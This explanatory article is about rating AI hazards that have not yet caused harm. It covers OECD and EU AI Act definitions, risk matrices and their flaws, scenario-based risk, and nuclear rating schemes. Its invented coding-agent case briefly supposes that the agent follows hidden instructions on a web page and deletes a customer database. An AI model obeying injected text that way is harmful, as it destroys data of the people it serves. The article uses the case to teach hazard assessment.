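# Rating AI hazards before they cause harm: likelihood, severity and exposure in audits and regulation

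## What is an AI hazard that has not yet caused harm, and who has to rate it?

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. Rating a hazard means judging how dangerous it is before it has hurt anyone and placing it on a scale, usually based on how probable the harm is, how bad it would be and how many people or systems it could reach. Engineers and inspectors have long rated worn cables and faulty valves this way. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence now have to do the same for AI systems, as do the auditors who examine those companies and the regulators who supervise them. Unrealised hazards, which are not known to have caused any harm, are difficult to rate because there is no injury or loss to measure.

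Two invented cases show what such a rater may face.

In the agent case, a software company with 60 developers uses a coding agent, a language model that writes programs and carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The agent has unrestricted internet access and shell access, which lets it run any command on the machine it is using. It can read stored credentials, the passwords and keys that open the company's code repository and a live database with the records of 200,000 customers. The developers run it on their own machines without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Nobody has to approve a command before it runs. Over six months the developers have started 3,000 sessions, and the company knows of no harm from any of them.

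In the cluster case, an AI developer owns a cluster of 1,000 H100-class accelerators (the H100 is an Nvidia chip for training and running large models). Any job on the cluster can load the weights of the company's models, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of a model. About 150 employees have accounts that can start jobs. The cluster keeps no record of these jobs, so once a job ends, nobody can find out who started it, which model it loaded or what it was for. This has gone on for eight months. Nobody knows of any misuse, but it would be hard to detect without records.

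### Hazard, barrier, event and harm

The terms for analysing such cases predate the technology. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), the glossary of Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards, also counts economic loss and disruption as harm. The wider definition suits both cases, which would probably damage data or cause financial loss before they harmed anyone's health.

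ISO/IEC distinguish a hazard from a hazardous event, which is an event that can cause harm. In the agent case, the hazard is that the agent can run any command, holds keys to live data and also reads text from strangers on the internet. A hazardous event would be the agent opening a web page with hidden instructions, following them and deleting part of the database. The harm would be the resulting losses to the customers and the company.

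The sandbox falls into a further category, the barrier, which is a safeguard between a hazard and harm. When an auditor finds the sandbox missing, the barrier has failed, but nothing has happened to anyone, so this is not yet an event. ISO/IEC use the term "protective measures" for what other safety engineers call barriers, and rank them by preference. Designing the hazard out comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because experience shows that even good guards can fail and that people may ignore instructions. For the agent, taking away the database key would be a design change, the sandbox would be a guard, and a memo asking developers to be careful would be information.

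The missing barrier in the cluster case is the job log. A log doesn't block misuse, but it may deter it and lets someone notice it in time to limit the damage. ISO/IEC treat the chance to avoid or limit harm after a hazardous event as a separate factor in the probability of harm, alongside exposure to the hazard and whether the event occurs. A log mostly improves that chance, whereas a sandbox mostly limits what a bad command can reach. Unlike a sandbox, the log also provides the evidence a rater would use to estimate everything else.

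Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses, and it means very little without one or the other. Suppose the agent does something destructive in one session out of 10,000, and sessions are independent. The chance of at least one destructive session is then roughly 26 per cent over the 3,000 sessions of six months, and about 45 per cent over a year at the same pace. OPSS tie the probability to how long the hazard is expected to last, so an early repair lowers the likelihood even if nothing about the agent changes.

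Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, whatever its likelihood. Permanently losing the customer database is more severe than losing an afternoon's code, even if losing the code is more likely.

Exposure is how many people or systems the hazard can reach, and for how long. Older sources disagree about where it belongs in a rating. ISO/IEC count it as part of probability, while OPSS considers the number of people a hazard could affect alongside severity. A rater who borrows from both may count the same 200,000 customers twice, once toward probability and once toward severity. It is safer to record exposure separately and then state where it enters the rating.

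A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, a 2023 survey of terms by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, records a working definition in which circumstances, rather than safety measures, prevented the harm. It gives the example of self-driving cars. Cars on sale with a known defect are a hazard, a car that fails to stop at an intersection and hits nothing is a near miss, and a car that causes harm there has produced an incident. Suppose the agent issues a command that would wipe the database, and the command fails only because a password expired the day before. This is a near miss because the password happened to expire in time. It would not be one if a sandbox had blocked the command, because a safety measure would have prevented the harm.

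### Where potential harm parts from actual harm

The most widely shared definitions for AI come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper they wrote for the OECD. They sort everything by whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm of at least one of four kinds:

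- harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard uses the same wording as that of an AI incident and lists the same four harms, except that the system "could plausibly lead" to them. Three further terms grade incidents and hazards by the severity of the harm.

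| Term | Harm | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | Actual | Any of the four kinds of harm |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm of the other two kinds |
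| AI disaster | Actual | A serious AI incident that upsets the life of a community or society, perhaps beyond what it can cope with alone |

The word "circumstance" lets a standing condition count as a hazard when no event has taken place. Perset and Aranda add that hazards lie in the design, training and operating context of a system as well as in the model. The OECD stocktaking had already named one hazard of the operating context, a system that makes inferences without human review, and an agent whose commands nobody approves is similar. The cluster fits the definition less well, because a rack of chips is not an AI system. It counts as a hazard only because someone could use the models it can access to do harm. Without access to model weights, the same chips would be hard to call an AI hazard.

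"Serious" describes the severity of the harm, not its probability. In 2023 the OECD considered reserving the term "serious hazard" for cases with a high probability of a serious incident, but the 2024 definition requires only that the incident be plausible. Both invented cases may therefore qualify as serious hazards if a rater can describe a plausible path to, for example, serious harm to property, even if that path is improbable. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction and warn that small hazards can add up to a serious one. Hazards still have to be rated after the definitions have sorted them into classes.

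Near misses also count as hazards in this scheme. The OECD reports that the expert group behind the definitions first gave them a separate tier, then dropped it because nobody could determine objectively how close an event had come to causing harm. That reason is fair, but dropping the tier puts a missing sandbox in the same category as an agent's failed attempt to wipe a database, which is much stronger evidence that harm will follow. A rater does better to distinguish between them.

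The EU AI Act of 2024 defines risk in nearly the same words as the ISO/IEC guide, as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ..." (European Commission, *Article 3*, online text). The definition does not prescribe how to combine the two. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood band and a severity band into one rating. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the definition unchanged.

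The AI Act's definition of risk covers harm that has not yet happened, but a malfunction is a "serious incident" only if it has led to death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. The original 2021 proposal also covered events that "might have led or might lead" to harm, as the OECD noted at the time. Legislators removed those words from the Act, although the EU's medical device rules still cover such events. An agent without a sandbox is therefore a risk under the Act but is not by itself a serious incident. Other duties may still apply to it.

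### Who rates, and what the rating decides

The company that runs the system is usually the first to rate a hazard. Its staff can read the code and the access rights, and they can ask the person who switched the sandbox off. When the company buys its AI from another firm, this knowledge is split between the two. The AI Act calls them the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The provider of the coding agent may know from tests how often the model follows hidden instructions, while the deployer knows which keys the agent can access, so neither can rate the hazard well alone.

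A company also has an incentive to rate its own hazards low, since a high rating costs money and delays work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point to the mixed record of self-checking in other industries and argue for independent auditors with secure access to non-public information. They want these auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the models it uses only internally, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Such an audit would cover the cluster case.

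The auditor produces a finding, a recorded statement that something falls short of a requirement. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If one developer saved one new key, a rating of the agent would be out of date. They also describe four levels of assurance and judge that the top two, where auditors rely least on what the company tells them, are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor of the cluster would have to rely on the staff's account of much of what the machines have done.

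Regulators oversee many companies but see each one in less detail. In the EU, they are national market surveillance authorities and the Commission, which acts through its AI Office. Regulators cannot inspect everything, so they use the results of risk assessments to set priorities, an approach OPSS call risk-based regulation. OPSS also note that some regulators use non-compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of harm. Non-compliance, such as a missing log, is easy to establish, but it is weak evidence of how likely harm is and no evidence of how severe it would be.

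People use a hazard's rating to decide what order to make repairs in, whether to report the hazard, and whether to stop the system. These decisions need different levels of precision in the rating.

A ranking is enough to decide the order of repairs. If the agent ranks above the cluster, engineers build the sandbox before the job log, and an error that inflates both ratings equally doesn't change that order. Reporting requires a threshold above which a hazard goes to the board or to an authority. Participants in the OECD's early workshops thought that severity should probably help to set it, and the law sets some of these thresholds. Stopping a system is the most demanding decision, because someone must weigh the possible harm against the certain loss of doing without it. ISO/IEC call a level of risk "tolerable" if society accepts it in a given context. A rater who wants to stop the agent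 has to argue that the risk is above that level and that no quicker repair would bring it down.

A report does not settle the other two decisions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident or hazard, seven of them mandatory, but expressly offers no guidance on preventive or corrective action.

### No frequency to count

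All three decisions depend on a likelihood, which is usually estimated by dividing the number of times the harm has occurred by the number of opportunities for it to occur. For an unrealised hazard, the first number is zero or unknown. The number of opportunities is known in the agent case (3,000 sessions), but neither number is known in the cluster case because the log that would have supplied both is missing.

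Public records do little to fill the gap. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, draws on press coverage, and a sandbox that was missing for six months and hurt nobody is unlikely to make the news. Better collection would help. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes seven choices in designing a reporting system, including how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it. It draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to discuss topics including the reporting of near misses. But a company can report only the near misses it notices, and the owner of the cluster would notice very few.

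Where data are scarce or absent, OPSS call for an expert to judge the likelihood, give reasons and state how uncertain the estimate is. Two competent raters can differ by a factor of ten or more on the likelihood of harm from the same missing sandbox, with no record of past harm to show whose estimate is closer.

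## How are likelihood and severity combined, and where does the combination mislead?

Two raters can agree on every fact about a hazard and still rate it differently if they combine likelihood and severity in different ways. A rater might look up the pair in a table, multiply two scores, or estimate probabilities and losses directly. Direct estimation loses the least information but is the most demanding for the rater.

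### The matrix in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, contains a risk matrix for hazards in military equipment and its software. It is still in use. For example, the Department of the Air Force (2026) equates the "High" rating in one unit's own matrix with the standard's "High".

The rater first picks one of four severity categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. The lower categories cover similar but milder harms. The rater then picks a probability level. The Department of Defense generally prefers figures where representative data exist, and otherwise accepts verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". The figures in the left-hand column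 below come from an appendix and are only guidance.

| Probability | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to under $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to under $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
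| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only to hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard there. In the agent case, a memo to the developers would therefore not move the hazard to Eliminated. If a risk is rated High or Serious, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts it.

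The probabilities in the left-hand column need a denominator. Suppose the company's staff put the chance that the agent leaks the customer records at 1 in 200 a year, and the cost at $20 million. The leak is then Catastrophic and Occasional, so its rating is High. But the developers start about 6,000 sessions a year, so the chance per session is below 1 in a million. Per session, the leak is Improbable, and its rating drops two levels to Medium although nothing about the agent has changed. The Department of Defense allows several denominators, including flight hours, years of service and the life of one item, and requires every programme to document its numerical definitions of probability. People who rate AI hazards should document their definitions too.

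For software, the standard has a second matrix that leaves probability out of the first assessment. The rater combines severity with the degree of control the software has, which depends on its autonomy, its authority over the system and the backups around it. The result determines how much analysis and testing the code needs, and the Department cautions against confusing it with a risk rating. This seems a sensible way to start assessing a coding agent, because an auditor can establish what the agent is allowed to do long before anyone can estimate how often it will go wrong. Under the standard's guidance, insufficient evidence should itself count as risk.

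### Multiplying scores

Instead of using the table, some raters score likelihood and severity each from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and treat the product as the size of the risk.

Suppose hazard A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and hazard B has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $1 million a year for A and $100,000 a year for B. If a rater gives A a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for severity, and gives B a 4 and a 2, multiplying the ratings produces a score of 5 for A and 8 for B. A company that makes repairs in order of score will start with B, although B's expected loss is a tenth of A's.

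The scores are ordinal, so a likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 1, but the numbers don't show how much higher. Here the gap between 1 and 4 in likelihood stands for a thousandfold difference in probability, and the gap between 2 and 5 in severity stands for a ten-thousandfold difference in loss. Multiplication treats them as factors of 4 and 2.5. The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the rater relabels the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same, but A now outranks B by 16 to 8. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues on such grounds for replacing ordinal scores entirely with probability distributions and ratio scales, on which 4 is twice 2.

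A matrix with dollar limits can have the same problem. If likelihood is measured per year, the military table rates A as Serious (Remote and Catastrophic) and B as High (Frequent and Critical). B again ranks first, largely because the top severity category has no upper limit, so a $10 billion loss counts the same as a $10 million one.

Adding a third factor makes the product look more precise than it is. Suppose an AI developer scored every hazard from 1 to 4 for likelihood, severity and observability, where an observability score of 4 means nobody would notice the failure, and then multiplied the three scores. The products would run from 1 to 64, but the 64 possible combinations would give only 16 different results. If nobody would notice either failure, an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 4 × 4) would tie with a frequent but trivial one (4 × 1 × 4). In the cluster case, the missing job log would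 score 4 for observability, which could by itself quadruple the product.

### Listing scenarios

The alternative to scores goes back to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who begin with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its consequence (x). The risk is the whole set of triplets:

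R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The table below does this for one year of the agent case. It splits the earlier example's 45 per cent chance of at least one destructive session among four scenarios. All the numbers are invented. The scenarios must not overlap, so a year with several accidents counts only under the worst one.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
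|---|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys a developer's unsaved work | 0.385 | $5,000 | 0.45 |
| The agent damages the live database, and staff restore it from a backup | 0.05 | $400,000 | 0.065 |
| Anything not on this list | 0.01 | $1 million | 0.015 |
| The agent leaks the customer records | 0.005 | $20 million | 0.005 |

The last column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against the losses gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. Multiplying each row's probability by its loss and adding the results gives an expected loss of about $132,000 a year, three quarters of which comes from the least probable row. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents this kind of expected value as a common engineering measure. Kaplan and Garrick think "probability times consequence" is a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with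 a frequent nuisance. They define risk as the curve itself, of which the expected loss is only the average.

The third row of the table addresses an old criticism of a large study of nuclear reactor accidents. Critics argued that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so any analysis leaves something out. Kaplan and Garrick concede this and propose a category for everything unlisted, with its own probability. Analysts always have some evidence about that probability, because nothing in the category has happened yet, but this evidence is weak for an agent that has run for only six months.

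A more common objection is that nobody can fill in the probabilities without data. Kaplan and Garrick reply by distinguishing frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, which measures how confident someone is given what they know. On this view, people need probabilities precisely because they lack data. The company in the agent case has no known harms to count, but its staff can still estimate a probability of 1 in 200 and explain why.

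Such a number can look more reliable than it is. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a single curve is not enough and want a family of curves instead. If the chance of a leak could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, the expected loss from that row alone is between $10,000 and $1 million a year, and a rater who reports only the middle value leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs.

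### Cox's case against matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 article by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Talbot (2018) summarises Cox as finding that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give very different risks the same rating.

In the military table, two hazards in the same cell can have very different expected losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million is Remote and Catastrophic, with an expected loss of $10. A chance just under 1 in 1,000 of losing $10 billion falls in the same cell, with an expected loss of nearly $10 million. This is partly because the Remote band covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. According to a presentation hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose the numbers. It had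 too few levels to make each one a tenth of the one before, so it skipped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a figure that "seemed 'unapproachable'".

Cox's more surprising result is that a matrix can rank hazards worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his example. The matrix has two levels of frequency and two of severity. It rates a hazard high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Each hazard's frequency equals the same constant minus its severity, so more severe hazards are always less frequent.

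Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 as medium, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. It rates a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 as low, but that hazard's risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example has a risk below 0.125 and every low hazard has a risk above it, so the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would get half of them right on average.

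How much this matters depends on how often real hazards lie on such a line. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that ranking errors can occur even when probability and impact are independent, and that a negative correlation makes them more likely. Cox acknowledged, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices can be very useful when probability and impact rise together. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation to be common, because people who manage risks have worked hardest to make the serious ones rare. The agent case fits that pattern, because leaked records are more serious than lost code but far less probable.

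Vatanpour and colleagues also tested the theory on real data. They used a matrix to rate twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, based on Canadian frequencies from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, and the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Yet the real infections produced no reversal between categories. A reversal appeared only when the researchers added invented data points that followed the same trend. The result is only slightly reassuring, because none of the real infections rated above medium, so the test had little chance of producing a reversal.

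Ranking has another problem that better bands cannot fix. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, points out that working down a priority list can fail to select the best set of repairs when their benefits are correlated. In the agent case, building a sandbox and removing the database key both protect the live database. If each would rank high on its own, a company might pay for both before the job log in the cluster case, although the second repair adds much less once the first is in place.

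### What matrices are good for, and how to repair them

Risk matrices remain in use because they are quick. Talbot accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them effective for getting timely results in workshops and for presenting complex information concisely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrix* recommends them for screening, to help decide which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. Groups can also use them without data, at least in the sense that members can agree that a hazard is "unlikely" even if they can't agree that its probability is 0.005.

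JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, reports on a paper whose literature search found no published studies showing that risk matrices improve risk management. This doesn't show that a workshop without a matrix would have done better. It is reasonable to use a matrix to separate the obviously urgent risks from the obviously trivial ones, and then to estimate the cases in between more carefully. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that the results should inform decisions but not determine them.

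Logarithmic bands are the most useful repair. If every step on both scales stands for a factor of ten, the rater can add the scores, because adding powers of ten multiplies the quantities they stand for. Hazard A is three steps less likely than hazard B and four steps more severe, so its total is one step higher, which is the correct order. But each band spans a factor of ten, so two hazards with the same total can differ by a factor of almost 100, and a hazard that leads by one step may be the smaller risk. A lead of two steps is always right, provided that the rater has put both hazards in the correct bands.

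Another fix is a severity override, which sets a minimum rating for hazards above a certain severity, however improbable they are. The military matrix has a mild version, in which a Catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium until it is eliminated. This minimum does little to set Catastrophic hazards apart, because improbable Critical and Marginal hazards are also rated Medium. A stricter rule, such as rating any possible loss above $1 billion High, would give hazard A the same rating as hazard B. But if raters can imagine almost any hazard causing a loss that large, almost every hazard would be rated High, so the rule needs a test for which scenarios are credible.

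Neither repair helps much with adding hazards up. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists among the limits of matrices that no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. If twenty teams each run an unsandboxed agent, each may report a low risk, and the company's board will see only low ratings even if the combined risk is higher.

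### Why expected loss may not settle a catastrophic risk

Calculated correctly, hazard A's expected loss is ten times hazard B's, but A isn't necessarily exactly ten times as important. Expected loss is a good guide when losses recur and somebody can pay them. Over 50 years, hazard B would cause about five losses of $1 million, and the company's actual costs would probably be near the average. Over the same period, hazard A would have a 99.5 per cent chance of costing nothing and a 0.5 per cent chance of costing $10 billion, and neither outcome is close to the average of $1 million a year.

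The ranking also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the company is worth $500 million. It cannot lose more than that, so its owners' expected loss from hazard A is only $50,000 a year, half that from hazard B. Customers and the public would bear the rest. A company that ranks hazards by its own expected loss will therefore put B first even if its arithmetic is correct, so an auditor has to ask whose losses the figure includes.

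An expected loss in dollars does not show whether people could reverse the harm or learn from it. Staff can restore a damaged database from a backup, but nobody can recall a model's weights once copies have spread. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that aviation and similar industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible or global harm would remove the chance to learn. The military standard accounts crudely for irreversibility by placing irreversible environmental damage one category above reversible damage of the same significance.

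If ruin or permanent loss is worse than its dollar value suggests, the rater can in principle give it a larger number and still take the average, which is roughly what economists mean by expected utility. In practice, the rater has to invent a figure for how much worse the loss is and multiply it by a probability that may be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the result can be almost any size.

Keeping likelihood and severity separate is more informative. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes, which lets a decision-maker limit the chance of the worst outcomes. A company might, for example, accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of losing more than $10 million. The agent in the table above has an expected loss of $132,000, which a firm of that size might well accept, but its chance of a loss above $10 million is 1 in 200, five times the limit.

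### How AI developers combine the two

A limit of this kind is called a risk tolerance, and the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly lack one. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined twelve developers' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how a company will manage catastrophic risks. They scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

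Stelling and colleagues recommend paired thresholds instead of a product or a matrix. If a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, reaches a set level, then the safeguards must reach a set level too. People can apply this rule without estimating a probability. But whoever sets the levels has to judge how likely and how severe harm would be with those safeguards in place, and the thresholds are only as good as that judgement. If a company doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate, its choice of safeguards implies a tolerance that outsiders cannot easily check. Several of the companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which gives neither a probability nor a severity and would let standards fall across the industry.

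The median score for risk analysis and evaluation as a whole was 17 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 39 per cent, the lowest such score of the four areas in the review. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so their estimates have no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's row for everything unlisted.

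These scores call for some caution because SaferAI's researchers helped write the scheme behind the criteria, and the review measures companies' written commitments, which may be more or less than what they do. The weakness may also have causes that no single company can remove. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point to a lack of stable scientific consensus and to standards that mostly predate general-purpose models. In the cluster case, the developer's framework may well specify which model capabilities call for stronger security, but without a stated tolerance the auditor has no level of risk against which to compare eight months of unlogged jobs.

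## How do nuclear, aviation and product-safety regulators rate a failure that hurt no one?

Unlike the auditor of the cluster, inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can use their agency's published thresholds for how much a reactor operator's mistake adds to the yearly chance of an accident. NRC staff rate a broken safeguard against these thresholds even if nothing went wrong while it was broken. Airlines and the European Union's product-safety authorities also rate failures that hurt no one, but they use other methods, which differ mainly in how much the rater must know about probabilities.

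### The Significance Determination Process

When NRC inspectors find that an operator has fallen short, they work out which safeguards were weakened and estimate how much this raised the yearly frequency of core damage, an accident in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail. The *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a chapter of the NRC's inspection manual, assigns the finding one of four colours based on the size of the increase. The thresholds are ten times stricter for a large early release of radioactive material, which is a worse outcome.

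| Colour | Safety significance | Added frequency of core damage, per year | Added frequency of a large early release, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | Low | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | Over 1 in 10,000 | Over 1 in 100,000 |

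The NRC has fixed the outcomes in advance, so the rater estimates only a probability and never has to multiply ordinal scores.

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid three times in 100 years, and only its diesel generators can then keep the core cool. All the diesels break down for a month. The chance of losing the grid in that month is 0.03 divided by 12, or 1 in 400. Working diesels would have made core damage very unlikely, so nearly all of that 1 in 400 is added risk, which is 25 times the threshold for a Red finding. If the diesels had been out for a day, the added risk would have been about 1 in 12,000, which is Yellow, and for an hour, about 1 in 290,000, which is White. The NRC calls the time the diesels are out of service the exposure time and includes any repair time in it.

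The calculation covers a degraded condition that lasted for some time, during which various accidents could have begun. For a single event, the NRC (2000) explained in an older appendix, the risk is instead the probability that the core could have been damaged at that moment, given everything known to be wrong. An agent that has run for six months without a sandbox resembles the degraded condition, and its failed attempt to wipe a database resembles the event.

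A condition receives a colour only if someone's poor performance caused it. If a pump fails because the company never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure, for example, the finding is the lack of an adequate procedure, and the pump's failure determines how much that matters. If nobody did anything wrong, the process doesn't rate the failure, however dangerous it was, although the NRC can deal with it in other ways, such as by making a new rule.

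When a finding doesn't fit the accident models, the NRC uses an appendix of qualitative criteria, including how much safety margin and how many layers of protection are left. A finding that looks worse than Green goes to a review panel, and the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

### INES and the loss of defence in depth

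The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7 and is used mainly to tell the public how serious an event was. Chernobyl is rated 7 and Three Mile Island 5. Levels 1 to 3 are called "incidents", whether or not anyone was harmed.

Most events at nuclear sites are failures of equipment or procedure that have no consequences. If raters looked only at actual harm, all of these would get a 0 and the scale would be little help in comparing them. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2009) therefore also includes criteria for damage to defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that a single failure doesn't cause an accident. An event rated only on these criteria cannot go above Level 3, and it can reach Level 3 only where the failure of every safeguard could lead to an accident of Level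 5 or more. The maximum rating is therefore lower for an event involving a small medical source in transit.

For a reactor at power, the rater has to establish whether anything challenged the safeguards, how often engineers expect such a challenge, and how much of the protection was still working. The IAEA calls the challenge an initiator. These are the basic ratings when no initiator occurred:

| State of the protection | Initiator expected (over 1 in 100 a year) | Initiator possible (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year) | Initiator unlikely (1 in 10,000 a year or less) |
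|---|---|---|---|
| Full, or within the plant's operating limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below those limits but still adequate | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In an IAEA example, a nuclear plant has four backup diesel generators. If one fails a test while the other three and the grid are available, the event is rated 0. If all four have been unavailable for a month and there was no other protection, the event is probably rated 3, because a loss of grid power would have caused an accident. Ratings are generally higher if grid power was actually lost. If the plant's protection only just coped with the loss, the event is rated 3, because one more failure would have caused an accident.

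The rater needs much less information than for the NRC's colours, only a frequency band and a rough category of protection. The drawback is that the method mostly ignores how long an outage lasted. The IAEA allows a lower rating if the outage was very short compared with the interval between tests, but diesels get the same rating of 3 whether they are out for a month or half a year.

A rater can raise the basic rating by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, if procedures were inadequate, or if the event reveals a poor safety culture. The increase cannot exceed one level even if all three apply, and the maximum rating is still 3.

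The IAEA uses a more direct method for research reactors and other specified facilities. The rater groups the safeguards into independent layers, counts the layers still in place, and bases the rating on that count and the worst that could happen if every layer failed. This removes most of the need for frequencies.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for six to eight years, and corroded the lid. The carbon steel there was normally 165 mm thick, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. At the hole, only a thin stainless steel lining held back coolant at full operating pressure, the NRC reported.

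The hole in the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant caused no accident, because the steel lining held. The GAO's *NRC Needs to More Aggressively and Comprehensively Resolve Issues* (2004) still described it as the most serious safety issue to face the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

Under the Significance Determination Process, the NRC found that the operator, FirstEnergy, had not properly carried out its programmes for controlling acid corrosion and correcting known problems. The lining could have burst, or a cracked nozzle could have shot out of the lid, and either would have drained coolant from the reactor. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003) estimated that the hole alone added more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the frequency of core damage. Its estimate for the cracked nozzle ranged from a few in 100,000 a year,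 which rates as Yellow, to a few in 10,000, which rates as Red.

These estimates depended on how fast the hole had been growing, which nobody knew. FirstEnergy's analysts suggested an average of 2 inches a year, but the closest laboratory experiments had produced rates of up to 7. The NRC's staff couldn't justify a most probable value, so they ran the analysis with an upper and a lower bound. FirstEnergy objected that a rate of 7 inches a year could only have been short-lived, and the NRC replied that it knew of no basis for that claim. The company did not contest the colour rating. The final letter is dated 29 May 2003, almost 15 months after the discovery.

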